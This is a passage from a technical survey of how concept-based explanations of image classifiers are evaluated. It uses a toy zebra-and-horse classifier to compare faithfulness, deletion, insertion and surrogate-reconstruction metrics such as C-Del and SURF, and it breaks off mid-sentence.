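It is hard to tell how much this inflates the score. In a proof, Wang and colleagues restrict the weights $\eta$ to values between $-1$ and 1. If that also held in the experiments, the term could shift the odds between two concepts by only about 2% for one patch in one update, because $J$ is 197. But PACE repeats the updates, and each builds on the last, so the total effect could be larger. The effect cannot be complete, because the faithfulness scores are not all 1.00. Explaining the test images again without this term and refitting the regression would show how much it inflates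 the score, but the paper reports no such run.

The criteria themselves have a deeper problem, which would remain even if PACE never used the label. Take an "explanation" with one entry per class, which puts a 1 at the class the transformer predicted and zeros everywhere else. It amounts to "this is an albatross because it is an albatross". On the three numerical criteria it would do as follows:

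| Criterion | PACE, average | Label copy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Stability | 0.11 | 0 if the predicted class survives the perturbation; at most 1.41 |
| Sparsity | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The logistic regression only passes the label on, so faithfulness is perfect. Sparsity is 0.5 on Color, which has only two classes, and at least 0.99 on the other datasets. Stability depends on how often a perturbation changes the transformer's prediction. An image scores $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if its prediction changes and 0 if it does not. The label copy would therefore beat PACE's average if fewer than about 8% of the predictions changed. It would beat the averages of SHAP, LIME, AGI and CRAFT, which range from 1.57 to 2.02, even if every prediction changed.

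The other two criteria are fairly easy to meet. One entry per class means 200 concepts for CUB, twice as many as PACE uses, but a code can shorten the list. Each of the 200 species gets its own pair of digits, one with 10 possible values and one with 20, and each value gets its own entry. This takes 30 entries, two of which are 0.5 for any image, and a logistic regression can still recover every class. Levels can be supplied by assigning every patch the concepts of its image, then computing the mean and covariance of the patches for each concept.

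Wang and colleagues support their objective with a theorem showing that, apart from a constant, the objective cannot exceed the sum of three mutual information terms. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. One term measures this between the predicted label and the concepts. A copy of the label maximizes that term, so the theorem does not rule out copying.

PACE's concepts do more than copy the label. $L_e$ forces them to fit the patch embeddings, and the example patches in the paper show recognisable things such as purple petals and green stems. But none of the numerical scores depends on $L_e or the example patches, so the scores don't provide evidence of this.

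Something close to label copying has happened with L2X, a method that explains a prediction by selecting pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one pixel per image. A second network, given only that pixel, classified the digit correctly 96% of the time. No single pixel holds that much information about a digit. The selecting network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, using a different position for each digit, and the second network had learned to decode it.

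They also prove that if each image has one definite class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution for methods of this type selects at most one pixel, provided that training penalises every extra pixel. Penalising longer explanations favours a code because a code is the shortest way to convey the class. Faithfulness and sparsity, as PACE's list defines them, reward the same combination of a recoverable label and a short vector.

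The risk also exists without such joint training. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method given the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the evidence warrants by leaving out features that count against it. Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy for pixel selection, an evaluator called EVAL-X. It trains on images with random parts hidden, so it never sees the selecting network's choices and cannot learn what they encode. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) then showed that, on film reviews, EVAL-X fails to flag "explanations" made by selecting words that tend to go with the predicted label, even though they use nothing else from the classifier.

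Every results table for concept vectors could include a copy of the label as an extra baseline, which takes almost no computation. If a method doesn't beat this baseline on any reported score, the results give no evidence that its concepts add anything to the label.

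## Does removing a concept change the prediction?

A deletion test removes a concept and runs the original network on what remains. If the network relied on the concept, its prediction should get worse. An insertion test starts with no concepts, adds them back and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. A copy of the predicted label can score well when it is the input to a new classifier, but copying the label helps less in a deletion test.

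### The test on the toy classifier

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by their importance for the class.
2. Remove the top concept, run the rest of the network, and record the class logit or, over many images, the accuracy.
3. Remove the next concept as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the recorded values against the number of concepts removed, and measure the area.

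The toy zebra photograph has the activation $(3, 2)$ and logits of 8 for "zebra" and 4 for "horse". Setting the stripes score to zero changes the activation to $(0, 2)$. The zebra logit falls to $2 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 = 2$ while the horse logit stays at 4, so the classifier now predicts "horse". Setting the body-shape score to zero as well brings both logits to 0.

| Order of removal | Zebra logit | Area under the curve | Prediction after the first removal |
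|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, then body shape | 8, 2, 0 | 6 | horse |
| Body shape, then stripes | 8, 6, 0 | 10 | zebra |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of $(8+2)/2 + (2+0)/2 = 6$ for the first row. A smaller area means a faster fall, so "stripes first" is the better ranking. Some researchers measure the area above the curve instead, in which case a larger area is better.

For insertion, the zebra logit rises from 0 to 6 to 8 if we add stripes first. Each value is 8 minus the deletion value at the same step, so on a linear layer the two logit curves contain the same information. This relationship doesn't necessarily hold for accuracy curves.

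The same concept can look like evidence for a class on a logit curve and evidence against it on a probability curve. Removing body shape lowers the "zebra" logit from 8 to 6, yet raises the probability of "zebra" from 98.2% to 99.8%, because body shape contributes 2 points to "zebra" but 4 to "horse".

### Removing pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE in 2019 by removing concepts from the picture itself. They looked for the smallest set of concepts whose removal makes the prediction wrong (the "smallest destroying concepts") and the smallest set that is enough for a correct prediction (the "smallest sufficient concepts"). In the toy example, both sets contain only stripes, because stripes alone give logits of 6 and 0.

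"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" tested this on 1,000 validation images from 100 ImageNet classes. Each image was cut into segments, and each segment was assigned to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Removing the top five concepts made Inception-V3 misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five to an empty image restored about 80% of the original accuracy. The paper also plots accuracy when concepts are added or removed in random and reversed order. This comparison is necessary because removing any large part of an image lowers accuracy somewhat.

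In a further test, examples of a class's four most important concepts were pasted at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Random guessing among a thousand classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. For these classes, the concepts can be enough for a correct prediction without their usual arrangement. The result also means that the network will confidently classify pictures that look nothing like a photograph, which makes every test that damages the picture harder to interpret.

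A concept that covers half the image will look important in a test that removes pixels, whatever it represents. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) therefore plots accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed rather than the number of concepts removed. Its method had a steeper curve than ACE on ten ImageNet classes.

### Removing weights

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, removed concepts in two places. Their method, CDISCO, finds the directions along which activations vary most and ranks them by their effect on the class. It then splits directions that mix unrelated things, such as one for "police van" that responded to both van parts and dogs' chests.

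The pixel test covered the parts of each image where a concept's map exceeded its 80th percentile. Inception-V3 lost at least 80% of its accuracy on nearly 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when the first concept was covered, and on 962 when the first five were covered.

For the other test, they left the images alone and set the layer's weights to zero where the concept vector has its largest entries. For the top concept of "lionfish", this was 204 of the 2,048 weights. They did the same with random weights as a control.

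| Accuracy | No removal | Five concepts removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.920 | 0.785 | 0.89 |
| Validation images | 0.762 | 0.676 | 0.734 |

On validation images, random weights account for 2.8 of the 8.6 points lost, so about a third of the drop is general damage. The other 5.8 points are evidence that the concept directions matter more than arbitrary ones.

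The two tests still give very different results for the same method. Covering five concepts ruins the predictions for nearly every class, while zeroing five causes a drop of less than nine points. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, each concept covers a fifth of the map, so five concepts can hide anything from a fifth of the picture to all of it, depending on how much they overlap. Zeroing a tenth of the weights, on the other hand, may leave much of a concept in place. Each result therefore depends on both the concept and how it was removed.

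### Removing concept scores

To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues set a concept score to zero, as in the toy example, rebuilt the activation from the remaining concepts and passed it to the second stage of a ResNet50. They used 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated the test with five random seeds. Removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of TCAV score, and adding concepts by Sobol index also raised it faster. The same held for three other ways of factorising the activations.

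This comparison changes only the order of the concepts, so it tests the ranking and not the concepts themselves. The Sobol index also has an advantage, because its formula shrinks concept scores towards zero and the test sets them to zero.

In their 2023 framework paper, Fel and colleagues compared eight importance estimators on ten ImageNet classes. On average, the estimators did better the closer the layer was to the output. For the last layer, the paper proves that four estimators give the best possible deletion and insertion curves for the logit:

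- occlusion, which sets a concept's score to zero and records the fall in the logit;
- the score multiplied by the gradient;
- integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline;
- RISE, which averages the output over random removals.

At a linear layer the logit is a sum of contributions, so removing the largest contribution first gives the steepest curve, and all four estimators rank concepts that way. Ranking by gradient alone can get the order wrong. Suppose a toy photograph has activation $(1, 3)$ for stripes and body shape, and the gradients of the "zebra" logit are 2 and 1. Stripes then contribute 2 points and body shape 3. Removing the concepts in order of gradient takes the logit from 5 to 3 to 0, while removing them in order of contribution takes it from 5 to 2 to 0.

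The Sobol index also fails because it grows with the square of the contribution. A concept that lowers the logit by 4 points would rank above one that raises it by 3, and removing the higher-ranked concept would raise the curve.

Fel and colleagues also use μFidelity, a metric that removes random sets of concepts rather than following a fixed order. It correlates the change in the output with the total importance assigned to the removed concepts. In the original toy photograph, removing stripes, body shape or both lowers the zebra logit by 6, 2 or 8. The contributions match these drops exactly, so their correlation is 1. The TCAV scores are both 1, which gives totals of 1, 1 and 2 and a correlation of about 0.76.

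The theorem is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because occlusion defines importance as the fall in the logit when a concept's score is set to zero, and the deletion test measures that same fall. The theorem also covers only the logit. A concept can add to the zebra logit and still make "zebra" less likely, as in the body shape example.

### FACE's scores

The deletion and insertion scores for FACE, from 2025, are more recent. Bhusal and colleagues measure accuracy, not logits. If $\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy after removing the top $k$ of $r$ concepts, their deletion score is

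$$\text{C-Del} = \frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{k=1}^{r} (\text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_k).$$

The insertion score, C-Ins, is the average accuracy as the concepts are added back. Higher is better for both. The scores below are for a ResNet-34 and use only images that it classified correctly. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, with three hair colours and "wearing hat" as the classes.

| Score and dataset | ACE | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
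|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Del, ImageNet | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| C-Del, COCO | 0.577 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| C-Del, CelebA | not reported | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| C-Ins, ImageNet | 0.691 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| C-Ins, COCO | 0.502 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| C-Ins, CelebA | not reported | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

With 25 concepts and a starting accuracy of 100%, a C-Del of 0.891 means that accuracy averaged about 7% over the 25 steps, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the first few removals.

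The lower CelebA scores partly reflect the number of classes. With every concept removed, the network always predicts the same class, which is correct a quarter of the time because the four classes are equally common. Even if accuracy dropped to 25% immediately, C-Del would be only 0.72.

FACE leads in every comparison, but part of its lead may come from a higher starting accuracy. In the formula, $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy on activations rebuilt from all the concepts, before any are removed. FACE trains its concepts to preserve predictions, and its accuracy stayed at 100% in every class tested. With CRAFT's rebuilt activations, accuracy on COCO's "train" class was only 40%. Accuracy can then fall by at most 0.4, which limits C-Del to about 0.38 however well the concepts are ranked.

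C-Del also depends heavily on how a method divides the evidence among its concepts. For the ImageNet class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues changed only the starting values of FACE's factorisation, from random numbers to a more structured choice. C-Del rose from 0.39 to 0.92, and the Gini index from 0.68 to 0.95. The network was the same in both runs, so its reliance on golf features cannot have changed. The scores rose because the second factorisation concentrated more of the importance in a few concepts.

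In the extreme case, one concept could point along $(3, 2)$ and stand for "the whole zebra". Removing it would leave an empty activation, so the curve would be as steep as possible, but the explanation would be useless. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) makes an exception for this case, saying that accuracy should fall sharply, but not because a single concept covers the whole object.

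C-Del and C-Ins also varied with the number of concepts, rising steeply between 5 and 25 and then levelling off. Part of the rise comes from the formula, because even if accuracy fell to zero after the first removal in both cases, C-Del would be 0.83 with 5 concepts and 0.96 with 25.

### What counts as removed?

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as measures of faithfulness, partly because the tests depend on a baseline, the value that replaces the removed concept. The baseline would have to delete that concept completely and leave all the others unchanged, and research on heatmaps has found that the common choices do not guarantee this.

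In the toy classifier, the choice of baseline can determine whether the prediction changes. Suppose half of its photographs are zebras with a stripes score of 3 and half are horses with a score of 0. Both 0 and the average, 1.5, are sensible baselines. Replacing a zebra's score of 3 with 1.5 gives logits of 5 for zebra and 4 for horse, so the prediction stays "zebra". It switches to "horse" when the baseline falls below 1.

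Zeroing a concept also does not always remove one concept cleanly. The toy activation's other exact split is into $(1, 0)$ for stripes and $(1, 1)$ for "striped animal body". Removing the second concept leaves $(1, 0)$ and logits of 2 and 0. The zebra logit falls from 8 to 2, as it did before, but the classifier still predicts "zebra" because some stripes remain and the evidence for "horse" is gone.

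Kumar and Ahuja's other reason is that the altered image or activation may be unlike anything the network processed in training. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so accuracy may fall because the input is unusual rather than because a concept is missing. They cite work on heatmaps in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The changed model still relied on an undesirable feature for real inputs, but explanations produced by perturbing the input no longer revealed that reliance.

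How much this objection matters depends on the layer. With a linear last layer, subtracting a contribution changes the logit by the same amount whether or not the activation is realistic. Kumar and Ahuja extend the objection to concept scores and weights without distinguishing between layers, which seems too strong for logit curves at the last layer. However, those curves only restate the contributions, which a single multiplication already provides. Researchers could learn something new by removing concepts at earlier layers or in pixels, but the objection applies fully there.

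### Making the removal more realistic

One response is to fill the gap with plausible image content (inpainting) instead of grey. MCD does this, which removes the most obvious artefact. But another model generates the filling and may put the concept back. For example, stripes are the most plausible filling for a gap in a zebra's flank.

Inpainting also works less well as more of the image is removed. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* avoids grey patches for the same reason as MCD, but warns that scores for heavily occluded images may still be unreliable. It omits the sufficient-concepts test because that test starts with almost the whole image missing.

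Masking removes a concept without filling the gap, so there is no need to choose a fill colour. HU-MCD, a successor to MCD, does this by simulating running the network on only the irregular region that remains. The outline of the gap may still reveal what was there. The network was also trained on complete images, so an irregular fragment is still unlike its training data.

A more principled option is to replace the concept with values that occur in real data alongside the rest of the image, and average the outputs. Kumar and Ahuja consider this more accurate but computationally demanding, and it needs a good model of what real inputs look like. It gives the prediction when the concept is unknown, whereas a baseline of zero gives the prediction when the concept is absent. In the toy dataset, replacing the stripes score with 0 half the time and 3 half the time gives average logits of 5 and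 4. Editing photographs to remove a feature comes closer to showing the prediction when the concept is absent, but someone has to make the edits.

Another remedy is to accept that removal does general damage and use random controls to estimate how much, as Graziani and colleagues did with random weights. This seems to give the most benefit for the effort of all these remedies, since it needs no extra model. But it only works if the random removal is about as large and as unnatural as the real one.

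### What a steep curve supports

A curve that falls much faster than the random control is good evidence that the removed material mattered to this network, but not that the concept's name describes that material correctly.

For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network actually relies on facial features, but the C-Del scores are too close to establish this. Across the four CelebA classes, C-Del was 0.604 for CRAFT and 0.635 for FACE, with standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.014 over five runs. Removing CRAFT's concepts did almost as much damage to the prediction as removing FACE's, so the network may well use both hair and facial features.

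A curve can also be steep when the explanation's list omits an important concept. Suppose the toy classifier had a third number for an upright mane, with a value of 3 in this photograph and a weight of 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse". This would raise the zebra logit from 8 to 14. If the explanation listed only stripes and body shape, a test on concept scores would rebuild the activation without the mane and produce the same curve as before: 8, 2, 0. The omission would be visible only in the starting value, which is 8 instead of the classifier's 14. A pixel test would leave the mane in the picture, so removing the stripes would give logits of 8 for "zebra" and 4 for "horse", and the prediction would still be "zebra".

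## Can the classifier's outputs be rebuilt from the concepts?

A deletion curve can miss a concept that the explanation leaves out, such as the zebra's mane, but a direct comparison of the rebuilt logits with the classifier's exposes the omission. Kumar and Ahuja base their definition of faithfulness on this comparison. An explanation is completely faithful if a function of the explanation alone, called a surrogate, reproduces the classifier's outputs for every image. In practice, researchers average the mismatch over $n$ test images:

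$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x d\big(y(x), \hat{y}(x)\big),$$

where $y(x)$ holds the classifier's outputs, $\hat{y}(x)$ holds the outputs that the surrogate computes from the explanation, and $d$ is a distance between them. Anyone who designs such a measure has to choose the surrogate and the distance, and the results depend heavily on both. The logistic regression in the PACE benchmark is one example of a surrogate.

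### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far too few to account for the predictions. Their method, ConceptSHAP, comes with a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. The surrogate is a small trained network $m$, with 500 hidden units, which turns the concept scores $s(x)$ back into an activation. The classifier's own second stage $g$ then turns that activation into a prediction. The score is

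$$\eta = \frac{\max_m \text{accuracy}\big[g(m(s(x)))\big] - a}{\text{accuracy}\big[g(h(x))\big] - a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts suffice for the classifier's full accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

In the toy dataset, half the photographs are zebras with scores $(3, 2)$ and half are horses with scores $(0, 2)$. The stripes score alone separates the two perfectly, so "stripes" has a completeness of $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$. The body shape score is 2 in every photograph, so its completeness is 0.

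Some concepts are informative only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If each concept is present half the time and an explanation omits just one of them, nobody can do better than guessing, so completeness drops from 1 to 0. They therefore measure a concept's importance by its Shapley value, which averages what the concept adds to every possible subset $T$ of the other concepts:

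$$\text{importance}_i = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(K - |T| - 1)!}{K!} \big[\eta(T \cup \{i\}) - \eta(T)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts. These importances add up to the completeness of the full set. In the odd-or-even example with two concepts, each gets 0.5. In the toy dataset, stripes get 1 and body shape gets 0, even though body shape contributes 2 points to every zebra logit. The Shapley value measures a concept's contribution to accuracy, and a constant contribution doesn't help to tell the two animals apart.

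Completeness compares the surrogate with the true labels, not with the classifier's predictions. If the classifier is right about 90 of 100 photographs and the surrogate is right about a different 90, completeness is 1 even though the two may disagree on as many as 20. Completeness therefore measures how much information the concepts contain about the task, and only indirectly measures faithfulness.

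### Rebuilding the activation

Zhang and colleagues compared outputs directly when they introduced ICE. Their surrogate adds up the concept directions, each multiplied by its score, and passes the rebuilt activation to the classifier's second stage. They report two numbers: the share of images on which the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class, and the relative error in the logit of the true class $t$:

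$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_x |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_x |y_t|}.$$

The earlier clustering example rebuilds the toy logits as 6 and 0 instead of 8 and 4. The relative error is 0.25 and the predicted class is still correct, but neither result reflects the error in the horse logit.

On ImageNet and CUB, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, had the best fidelity. Non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. Fidelity improved with more concepts. With at least 30, replacing the network's last layers with the surrogate reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

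*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* takes a different approach, in which a concept can span several directions. Everything outside the concepts goes into a residual, so the concepts' contributions and the residual add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant. The method measures completeness from the class weights alone:

$$\eta_{\text{MCD}} = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the weight vector $w$ that lies outside all the concepts. If the toy explanation contains only stripes, the score is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ for "zebra" and 0 for "horse".

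The paper's experiments add concepts until this score reaches 0.5. In its police van example, the concepts seem to be windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two contribute most of the logit, and only the residual, which has no interpretation, lowers it. The contributions add up exactly to the logit only when the residual is included.

### The requirements behind SURF

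In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja proposed a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), based on three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the mental arithmetic that connects an explanation to a prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances.
- The distance should cover all classes, not only the predicted or the true one.

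Their surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_i \alpha_{k,i}\, s_{k,i},$$

where $s_{k,i}$ is the score of concept $i$ in the explanation of class $k$, and $\alpha_{k,i}$ is its importance. It has no trained parameters. SURF then reports an error over all $C$ logits and another over all $C$ probabilities:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{nC} \sum_x \sum_k |y_k - \hat{y}_k|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_x \sum_k |p_k - \hat{p}_k|.$$

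The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the surrogate's output to match the classifier's, so it runs from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on the likely classes. The logit error gives every class equal weight, but its scale differs between networks.

Kumar and Ahuja object that the surrogates of ConceptSHAP and ICE are too complex, don't use the importances and check only one class. The objection about complexity is weak for ICE because, at a linear last layer, its rebuilt logit is the sum of each concept score multiplied by its importance, plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the same form as SURF's formula. SURF differs mainly in testing whatever importances the user is shown, whereas the ICE measure recomputes them from the network.

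Suppose an explanation of the toy classifier has the right concepts but swaps the importances for "zebra", giving $(1, 2)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. The rebuilt zebra logit is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 = 7$ and the horse logit is still 4, so the top class is correct. But the explanation attributes 3 points to stripes and 4 to body shape, when the true contributions are 6 and 2.

| Measure for the swapped importances | Zebra photograph $(3, 2)$ | Horse photograph $(0, 2)$ |
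|---|---|---|
| Classifier's logits (zebra, horse) | 8, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Rebuilt logits | 7, 4 | 4, 4 |
| ICE relative error | 0 | 0 |
| SURF logit error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SURF probability error | 0.03 | 0.38 |

On the zebra photograph, SURF's probability error is only 0.03, even though the explanation ranks the two concepts in the wrong order. The mistake shows up on the horse photograph, where there are no stripes and the excessive weight on body shape produces a tie. A small error on one image is therefore weak evidence that the importances are correct, so the test has to include images in which the concepts vary.

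### A sanity check with random explanations

Nobody knows how faithful an explanation of a real network truly is, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations that they could rank by faithfulness in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained further on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs in 101 classes.

Kumar and Ahuja used three explanations. The perfect one has one concept per class, whose direction is the class's weight vector scaled to length 1 and whose importance is the vector's original length. The second keeps these directions, but its importances are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The third has random importances and random directions. A good measure should give no error for the perfect explanation, a larger error for the second, and the largest for the third. The results are averages over ten runs, and rank correlation compares the order of all 101 classes.

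| Explanation | Measure | Top-1 agreement | Rank correlation | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 0.13 | 2.70 | 0.862 |
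| Fully random | ConceptSHAP | 97.6% | 0.02 | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| Fully random | ICE | 3.3% | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| Fully random | SURF | 1.3% | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.883 |

The ICE measure gives random importances a perfect score because it never uses importances. On top-1 agreement, the ConceptSHAP measure scores random concepts higher (97.6%) than perfect ones (9.0%). Its trained network has about a million parameters and can learn to extract the class from arbitrary directions. It did so here, but its logit error of 168.2 shows that its outputs were still far from the classifier's logits.

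The 9.0% seems to reflect a failure of training, not a flaw in the definition of completeness. The small network receives one concept score at a time and turns it into an activation of 2,048 numbers. If the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u$ for which $w_k \cdot u = |w_k|$ for every class, and turning each score $s$ into the activation $s\,u$ would reproduce every logit exactly. Completeness is defined by the best possible map, which training didn't reach. The result is still a good reason to avoid surrogates with trained parameters, because a bad score may come from the surrogate and not the explanation.

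SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but the perfect one gets its score by construction. It multiplies an image's score along a class's weight vector by the vector's length, which is the classifier's last layer written differently. In the toy classifier, this explanation of "zebra" has a single concept, the direction $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The photograph scores 3.58 on this concept, the concept's importance is 2.24, and the product is 8. This amounts to explaining the label "zebra" by a high score for looking like a zebra. SURF's logit error would penalise an explanation that copied only the predicted label, because that loses the differences between logits, but an explanation that copies all the logits gets a perfect score.

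Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF measures only faithfulness and recommend pairing it with an analysis of interpretability.

### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per output. On Caltech-101, they used the same ResNet-50. On CelebA, a MobileNetV2 predicted whether each face had certain attributes. On UTK-Face, a vision transformer estimated people's ages, so its error is in years. Dashes mark combinations they could not test. For example, ICE and CRAFT require non-negative activations, but the transformer produces negative ones.

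| Method | Caltech-101: top-1 agreement | Rank correlation | Logit error | Probability error | CelebA: logit error | CelebA: attribute accuracy | UTK-Face: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 3.40 | 0.932 | 6.77 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 3.28 | 0.882 | 7.75 | 51.0% | – |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 3.19 | 0.878 | 6.87 | 19.6% | – |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 3.33 | 0.628 | 5.55 | 76.1% | – |
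| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 2.60 | 0.426 | 2.83 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 1.97 | 0.384 | – | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 1.04 | 0.195 | 3.16 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

Most of the differences don't show up in top-1 agreement. ICE matches the classifier's top class for 98.9% of the images, yet its probability error is 0.628. The sparse autoencoder does best on Caltech-101, but even there it puts about a fifth of the probability on different classes than the classifier does. On UTK-Face, its rebuilt ages differ from the transformer's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while those estimates differ from people's true ages by 5.14 years.

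Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In their sanity check on the same network, a fully random explanation had a logit error of 3.17, and CDISCO, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT and ICE all had larger errors.

Kumar and Ahuja found that the sparse autoencoder also ranked first on two other networks, with probability errors of 0.226 on an InceptionV3 and 0.567 on a VGG11. Its logit error on the VGG11 was only 0.47, so small logit errors can still change the probabilities a lot.

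They blame the poor scores partly on how the methods find concepts. Every method except ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder learns a class's concepts only from images of that class. SURF then uses the zebra concepts to compute a zebra logit for pictures of pianos, which are nothing like the images the concepts were learned from. This test is fair for explanations meant to cover the whole output, but less fair for methods meant only to explain why the classifier labels zebra pictures as zebras.

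Another cause is the residual. If it is included, MCD's contributions add up exactly, but Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero because it has no meaning for a reader. That seems right, since an explanation shouldn't get credit for a part that nobody can understand.

The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts shared across all 101 classes and could use any five of them for a given image. The other methods had the same total, five per class, but had to use the same five for every image of a class.

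### Importances that are not weights

SURF multiplies each importance by a concept score and treats the result as a contribution to the logit. This suits MCD because Kumar and Ahuja took its importances from the classifier's weights. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance and ConceptSHAP's Shapley values are shares of accuracy, so the calculation doesn't suit either method.

In the toy photograph, CRAFT's indices for "zebra" are 0.9 and 0.1, and for "horse" they are 0 and 1. SURF's formula turns them into a zebra logit of $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ and a horse logit of 2. The true logits are 8 and 4, so the logit error is 3.55 and the probability error is 0.27. The concepts and the Sobol indices are both correct, so these errors come only from using the indices as weights.

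Sobol indices also have no sign, so they cannot represent evidence against a class. This may explain why CRAFT's attribute accuracy on CelebA is 19.6%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Because the scores and importances are non-negative, every concept can only push the prediction towards "present", but most attributes are absent from most faces.

A uniform error in scale can't explain the difference between CRAFT's rebuilt logits and the classifier's. Rank correlation compares only the order of the logits, so it would be 1 if CRAFT's were too small by the same factor for every class, but it is 0.068.

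But the factor can differ between classes, which also changes their order. Suppose the toy classifier had another class with weights $(1, 0.5)$, half those of "zebra". Its logit for the photograph would be 4, but its Sobol indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1, because they measure shares within a class. SURF would rebuild a logit of 2.9 for both classes and lose their order. The same effect occurs in the sanity check, where each class has one perfect direction. A random importance there changes only the scale of that class's logit, and this alone lowered the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.13.

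The low rank correlations therefore do not show whether the concepts from CRAFT and ConceptSHAP can rebuild the classifier's outputs. They are better evidence against MCD, which scored 0.145. Its importances are true weights, so its errors must come from its concepts or the missing residual. ICE is harder to judge because Kumar and Ahuja computed its importances with TCAV. TCAV's directional derivatives would be true weights, but its scores between 0 and 1 would not. Fitting a single scale factor per class before measuring the error would remove errors of scale, so any remaining error would come from the concepts or their relative importances.

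### More concepts

An explanation with more concepts should come closer to the classifier's outputs, though people can keep only a few items in mind. The usual numbers are arbitrary, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT and ACE. Kumar and Ahuja increased the number on Caltech-101 to see how much faithfulness it bought. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved throughout, and both levelled off, which suggests a natural place to stop. (MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number grew, contrary to an earlier deletion test.)

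The results for ICE conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that fidelity rose with the number of concepts. They rebuilt the activation and scored only the true class, whereas SURF uses the stated importances and scores every class, including those the concepts were not meant to explain. Adding concepts can make the rebuilt activation more accurate without improving the importances or the outputs for the other classes.

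### What a good reconstruction guarantees

SURF applies only to the final linear layer. Before that, a concept's effect on the logits depends on the rest of the activation, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce them. In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved results that also hold for earlier layers. They treat a concept method as an encoder, which turns an activation into concept scores, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into an activation. They define three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen set of images:

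- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activation and the decoded one.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the classifier's outputs and the outputs that its second stage computes from the decoded activation.
- The model completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

They prove that

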